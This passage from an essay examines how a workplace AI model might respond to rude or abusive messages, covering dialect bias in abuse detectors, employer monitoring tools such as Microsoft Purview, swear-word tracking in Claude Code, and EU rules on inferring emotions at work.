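The most obvious harm is lost work. Suppose the user in message A, who presents at five, has been arguing with the assistant since half past four. A demand to rephrase takes one more turn, and an angry user may well spend several more disputing it. If the assistant refuses to help, the user has to find a colleague who is free and explain the whole problem again. Ending the chat has the same effect, and the user may also lose the record of what they have already tried, unless the tool lets people recover it, as Anthropic's does.

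Being cut off may also hurt or anger people. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* cites research on robots that discusses the emotional impact of an unwanted exit. Being cut off may feel worse in an office because the user didn't choose the assistant and can't switch to a competitor.

An assistant that refuses to help rude users will also refuse some who have not been rude, because detectors raise false alarms, and they do so more often for African American English. Requiring repeated offences before refusing protects dialect speakers less than one might expect.

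Suppose a tool closes a chat after a detector flags three messages in a row. Take the invented false-alarm rates used earlier, 2% for harmless messages in SAE and 4% for those in AAE. If every mistake were independent of the last, the chances that three harmless messages in a row would all set off the detector are:

SAE: 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 8 in a million

AAE: 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 64 in a million

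Both numbers are tiny, though the gap between the groups has grown from twofold to eightfold. But the calculation treats the detector's mistakes as independent, and they aren't. Someone who writes "don't be loading" in one message will probably use similar grammar in the next, and if that grammar set off the detector once, it is likely to do so again. The second and third flags therefore add almost no evidence that this writer is being abusive, and the chance of having the chat ended could be thousands of times higher than calculated.

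A warning to stop being abusive wouldn't help the person who wrote message D much either, because they could only guess at what they had done wrong. They might delete the swear word, keep the grammar and get another warning. They might also conclude, correctly, that they were warned because of the way they talk.

These harms differ greatly among the four responses. A mistaken request for civility is annoying and may be insulting, but the user still has their formula. If the assistant uses one of the other three by mistake, the user also loses the help.

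### What to do about messages B and E

The assistant should answer message B with the formula and set no conditions. The user has a real request and a fair complaint, since the assistant got three formulas wrong, and none of the arguments above justifies making them wait. Anthropic's instruction to decline only when helping would risk serious harm also supports giving the formula.

It is less clear whether the assistant should also ask for civility. The request would be legitimate, but right after a third failure it would sound like a change of subject, so the assistant would do better to ignore "useless idiot". If the formula works and the user keeps adding insults to each new request, the assistant can reasonably say, "I'll keep working on this with you, but please drop the insults." It should say this only once and keep helping, even if the insults continue.

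Message E is different because the user has sent twenty turns of slurs and asked for nothing, so there is no work to protect. Ending the chat could prevent a possible harm to the model and show anyone watching that the slurs aren't acceptable. These benefits are uncertain, but they are enough to justify ending the chat because the user would lose very little.

The assistant doesn't have to wait for the twentieth turn. It could begin by offering to help: "Is there something you're working on that I can help with?" Some people who start this way have just lost an hour's work and will say so when asked. If two or three such offers get only more slurs, it should give a clear warning:

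"I can help with work here, but I'll close this chat if the slurs continue. You can open a new one at any time."

If the user carries on and the tool allows it, the assistant can end the conversation. If the tool doesn't allow it, the assistant can get most of the benefit by giving short, flat replies that repeat the offer of help and ignore the slurs. The assistant should keep the chat open if anything suggests that the user may be about to hurt themselves or someone else.

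If the user opens a new chat a minute later and writes "ok, how do I total column D", the assistant should tell them.

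## What changes when the employer sets up the tool

An employer that sets up an assistant decides how it talks, which messages it blocks and who can read the conversations later. A colleague whose job is to review conversations may therefore read a message like "this fucking macro", which someone using an assistant at home could keep private.

Microsoft's products are useful examples because Microsoft publishes instructions for them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is its assistant for Word, Excel, Teams and other office software. Microsoft Purview is a set of tools for protecting a company's data and monitoring what staff do with it.

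### What an employer can set

Tone is the simplest thing to set. An employer can write "keep replies professional and don't swear" in the system prompt. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should follow that instruction but refuse an order to demean staff.

Banning words is riskier, and the effect depends on whose words the employer bans. Users lose nothing if the assistant can't swear, but a ban on their own swearing would block message D, where "shit" means "thing", and leave the problem with loading the Q3 numbers unsolved.

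Copilot also has a content filter, which Microsoft says covers sexual material, violence, hate speech, fairness concerns and self-harm. Profanity isn't on the list, so message A should get through. Message C, the joke about killing Dave, is less certain to get through because it mentions violence.

Some employees need to work without the filter. For example, an HR investigator who wants Copilot to summarize a harassment complaint has to give it the slurs in the complaint. Microsoft lets an administrator choose which employees see a switch that turns the filter off. Every conversation starts with the filter on, and turning it off affects only that conversation. Other protections, such as those against copyright violations, always stay on.

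Microsoft tells administrators that the switch doesn't affect agents, which are assistants built for particular tasks, but tells users on its help page that it does. An employer should test this before relying on either account.

Companies that build their own assistants in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can adjust how strict the filter is. Ferreira, in *New Content Moderation Settings for AI Prompts in Microsoft Copilot Studio*, repeats Microsoft's warning that stricter moderation may produce fewer responses, and for a user with a deadline, getting no response has the same effect as a refusal.

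An employer can also tell the assistant when to involve a person, and connect it to the help desk or the security team. Without that connection, the assistant can only give the user a phone number, and it must not claim to have alerted anyone.

### What an employer can see

Purview's Communication Compliance tool checks emails, Teams messages and conversations with Copilot. Microsoft also offers employers ways to check what staff type into other companies' AI tools, for an extra charge. The process has four steps:

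1. An administrator chooses whose messages to check and what to look for.
2. The software compares prompts and replies with keyword lists and classifiers.
3. Each match goes into a queue, where a reviewer can read the full message.
4. The reviewer closes the case, escalates it or contacts the sender.

An employer can also put every AI conversation in the queue by setting no conditions. Microsoft suggests this for companies that want to learn how their staff use AI.

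As a safeguard, the software replaces names with pseudonyms by default, and Microsoft says a person must look at a message before anyone acts on it. Microsoft also says the indicators for harassing messages are off until an administrator turns them on. But a pseudonym does little to hide who wrote a message if someone complains in it about Dave's 8 a.m. meeting, which only four people attend.

Microsoft describes what each classifier is meant to detect. Applied to the five example messages, its descriptions suggest the following results, although only a test could confirm them:

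| Message | Closest classifier | Likely match? |
|---|---|---|
| A: swearing at a macro | Profanity ("expressions that embarrass most people") | Yes |
| B: "You useless idiot" | Harassment (based on traits such as race, gender or age) | No |
| C: joke about killing Dave | Threat (violence or damage to a person or property) | Yes |
| D: "This shit don't be loading" | Profanity | Yes |
| E: twenty turns of slurs | Harassment | Yes |

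Of the first four messages, B is the only real insult and the most likely to go unflagged. That isn't exactly a fault, since B harms no colleague, but it means a count of flags would be a poor measure of rudeness to the assistant.

The English profanity classifier needs a message of at least five words, so "fix this shit" is too short. Microsoft suggests adding a keyword list to catch short messages, but a list would flag "shit" whatever it meant.

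A reviewer may also lack context. Purview lists prompts and replies separately, and if only the prompt matches, it creates an entry only for the prompt. The reviewer could therefore open message C without seeing the next line, in which the user accepts an offer to move the meeting to ten.

A flag can also lead to monitoring of a person's other activity. Employers use Purview's Insider Risk Management tool to find staff who might steal data or break security rules. Microsoft says an employer can set it to start scoring someone's activity after they send potentially threatening or harassing messages, or after a poor performance review, on the theory that stress at work sometimes leads to risky behaviour. Microsoft acknowledges that most people under such stress do nothing malicious. If an employer's policy covered AI chats, a joke about an early meeting could lead to closer monitoring of the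 files its author downloads.

### Counting swear words to measure frustration

The company that makes the assistant may also track users' swearing. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that part of the code appeared to search users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating".

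The search used a regular expression, a fixed pattern of characters that a program looks for in text. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes the developer Rahat Chowdhury, who found that a match only added a "negative" label to Anthropic's usage data and didn't change the assistant's behaviour. Alex Kim, another developer who analysed the code, told Scientific American the same. Kim thought Anthropic used the count to see whether frustration rose or fell between releases.

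Anthropic didn't reply to the magazine, but Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed publicly that the company used the signal to judge whether people were having a good experience. He said the count appeared on a dashboard that staff called the "f***s" chart. The reports were right about the detector, but the headline's "every time you swear" overstates what a fixed pattern can catch.

A crude count is good enough for Anthropic to compare one month with the next. If the pattern wrongly counts some people's harmless swearing in March, it will probably do so in April too, and the errors will largely cancel out, but they don't cancel out in a record about one employee. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that companies can reuse a signal in ways users didn't expect or agree to. Neither article suggests that Anthropic shared these labels with employers.

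Chowdhury also found a fuller mood detector that ran only for Anthropic's own employees. When one of them seemed frustrated, the tool asked whether they wanted to share the conversation as a bug report. This is a fairly good design for any employer, because it treats frustration as a sign that the product has failed and lets the employee decide what to send.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

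In the European Union, some frustration detectors are illegal. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to employers that use them. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include online spaces, contractors and job applicants.

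The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, meaning data that software extracts from someone's body or behaviour. But the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" does, and the Commission argues that the ban should have the same scope for consistency. On that reading, what matters is where the software gets its evidence:

| What the software does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
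| Infers anger from an employee's typed words | No |
| Infers anger from the way an employee types | Yes |
| Infers anger from an employee's voice | Yes |
| Detects a raised voice without inferring an emotion | No |
| Infers anger from a customer's voice | No |

An employer's software may therefore label message B "angry" because of "useless idiot", but not because the user typed it unusually fast. If the user spoke the message, the software couldn't base the label on their tone of voice.

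This distinction is defensible because people choose their words to communicate, whereas a shaking voice can reveal what they would rather keep to themselves. But one reason the Act gives for the ban is that people express emotions differently across cultures, which makes the software unreliable. That objection applies to text as well, since models often judge a tweet's mood differently when its dialect changes.

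Purview's monitoring already includes what Microsoft calls "sentiment analysis" of messages. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover this if the software analyses only text, although data protection law still applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could decide that the ban does cover typed text.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft, and an employer can't use the medical exception to look for burnout or general stress. An employer could monitor the anxiety of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use the results to judge their performance. Outside these exceptions, the Commission would allow a call centre to use emotion recognition to train staff if HR never saw the results and the results had no effect on anyone's job.

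The Act still prohibits emotion recognition at work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, including a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent. The amendments also moved the deadlines for "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new deadlines apply to emotion recognition that the Act allows, such as detecting anger in customers' voices.

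People who work through apps, such as couriers, have broader protection. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, 2024) prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring to process any data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover a score based on typed messages. EU countries had until the start of December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements*.

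These laws limit what an employer may infer. An assistant can follow them by responding to the fault and the deadline without scoring the user's anger.

### Shared channels and private chats

If someone posts message A in a team channel, the assistant should give the same fix as in a private chat. It should be more careful with the wording around the fix, because other people will read the reply and haven't agreed to its tone. A user who has told the assistant "you can swear, you know" in private has agreed only for themselves, so the assistant should keep its language clean in the channel.

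Public criticism also does the user more harm than private criticism. If repeated insults justify asking for civility, the assistant should ask in a private message where it can, because posting "Please drop the insults" in the channel would reprimand the user in front of eleven colleagues. A slur that demeans colleagues is an exception. A short objection in the channel is appropriate then because they have already seen the slur.

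The assistant must also keep private conversations out of the channel. If the user told it in private that they were panicking about the presentation, it shouldn't post "I know you're stressed about five o'clock" for the team to read.

Message C is a little more delicate in public because Dave may be in the channel. The assistant can still reply, "Want me to suggest 10 a.m. instead?" This doesn't repeat the joke, and Dave can answer it himself. If he or anyone else takes the message as a threat, they can report it in Teams, provided the employer has turned that feature on.

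### Should it warn people that their messages are stored?

Before staff send their first message, the employer should tell them what the company stores, who can read it and what would prompt someone to do so. A short notice above the chat box could explain this.

The assistant shouldn't add a warning just because someone swears. "Please remember that your employer may review this chat" is true, but straight after message B it would sound like a threat, and it wouldn't fix the formula.

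The assistant should speak up when a user clearly believes the chat is private and is about to reveal something sensitive. If someone writes "just between us, I've got an interview on Friday", the assistant could reply, "Before you say more, your employer may be able to read this chat. I don't know whether anyone does." It should answer just as plainly if a user asks whether the chat is private. An assistant usually can't see the company's monitoring settings, so it shouldn't promise confidentiality.

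### When should it pass on a threat?

Message C in its ordinary sense needs no report. Suppose the user instead writes, "Dave locks up alone on Thursday. I'll be in the car park at seven with a knife." This message names a victim, a time, a place and a weapon, and it lacks the exaggeration that marked C as a joke. It could still be a line from a thriller or a security exercise, so the assistant should consider the earlier messages. If nothing in them suggests either, it should treat the message as a real threat.

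The assistant should ask the user directly whether they intend to hurt Dave, urge them to contact emergency or crisis services, and refuse anything that would help with an attack. It should also alert a person without waiting for the answer, because someone planning an attack would have good reason to deny it.

The alert should go to someone the employer has chosen and trained for this, such as a duty security officer. It shouldn't go automatically to the user's manager, who might be Dave, or to a whole department. The assistant should send the exact words and enough of the conversation to judge them, without adding a diagnosis of the user. The officer can then decide whether to call the police and how to warn Dave.

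Purview's review queue is no substitute, because a message can sit there until after Thursday. An employer that wants its assistant to pass on threats has to connect it to someone who will answer at once, and should tell staff it has done so. If a user asks whether the assistant has alerted anyone, the assistant can decline to give details, but it shouldn't lie.

A classifier shouldn't send these alerts alone, because real threats are so rare that most of its flags would be wrong. Suppose it flags 500 jokes like C and one real threat in a year. A reviewer could read them all by checking about ten a week, but if each flag triggered a call to security, the company would treat 500 people as potential attackers to find one. An assistant that can weigh details like the car park and the knife should raise far fewer alarms, though it could also miss a vaguely worded threat.

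Harassment usually leaves more time to respond. If a user asks for an email mocking a colleague's accent, the assistant should decline and could offer to write a civil version of any complaint behind it. It needn't report the request, because the colleague has received nothing. If the user says they will keep sending such messages until the colleague quits, they have described a plan to harm someone, and the case for telling HR is much stronger.

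Often the person typing will be the victim. The assistant should then explain how to report the harassment, offer to help write down what happened, and let them decide whether to report it unless somebody is in immediate danger. An automatic report could expose them to retaliation before they are ready. The assistant should also give them a contact other than their own manager, in case the manager is responsible.

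### How much should an employer monitor?

Employers have good reasons to monitor some messages. In many countries the law requires them to protect staff from violence and harassment, and a company that ignored the car park message would be hard to defend. Financial firms must supervise certain communications. A company may also worry about its reputation, as DPD did after its chatbot swore at a customer, but far fewer people see what an internal spreadsheet assistant writes.

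Workers' strongest objection is that the same tools collect far more than these purposes need. An assistant is most useful to people who can admit that they don't understand something or have broken it. If they expect a reviewer to read the conversation, they may hide mistakes, or paste company data into a personal chatbot that the employer hasn't approved. It's unclear how often monitoring has this effect, but the risk is to the employer as well as the worker.

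Monitoring also affects staff unequally, because detectors wrongly flag some dialects more often than others. Human review may not correct this. Microsoft hides names from reviewers partly to reduce bias, yet annotators labelled fewer tweets in African American English offensive when they knew the dialect. A reviewer who sees only a pseudonym and a highlighted "shit" may repeat the classifier's mistake. Training reviewers to recognise dialect would probably help more than showing them names.

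The employer's reasons support looking for threats and for harassment of colleagues, but they hardly support looking for profanity in private chats with an assistant, where nobody else sees the swearing. Microsoft offers a ready-made policy for inappropriate text that makes this distinction. It uses the company's threat, discrimination and harassment classifiers and leaves out profanity. An employer that still wants to know how often its assistant makes people swear can count the swearing across the whole company, without names, and use the total to decide what to fix.
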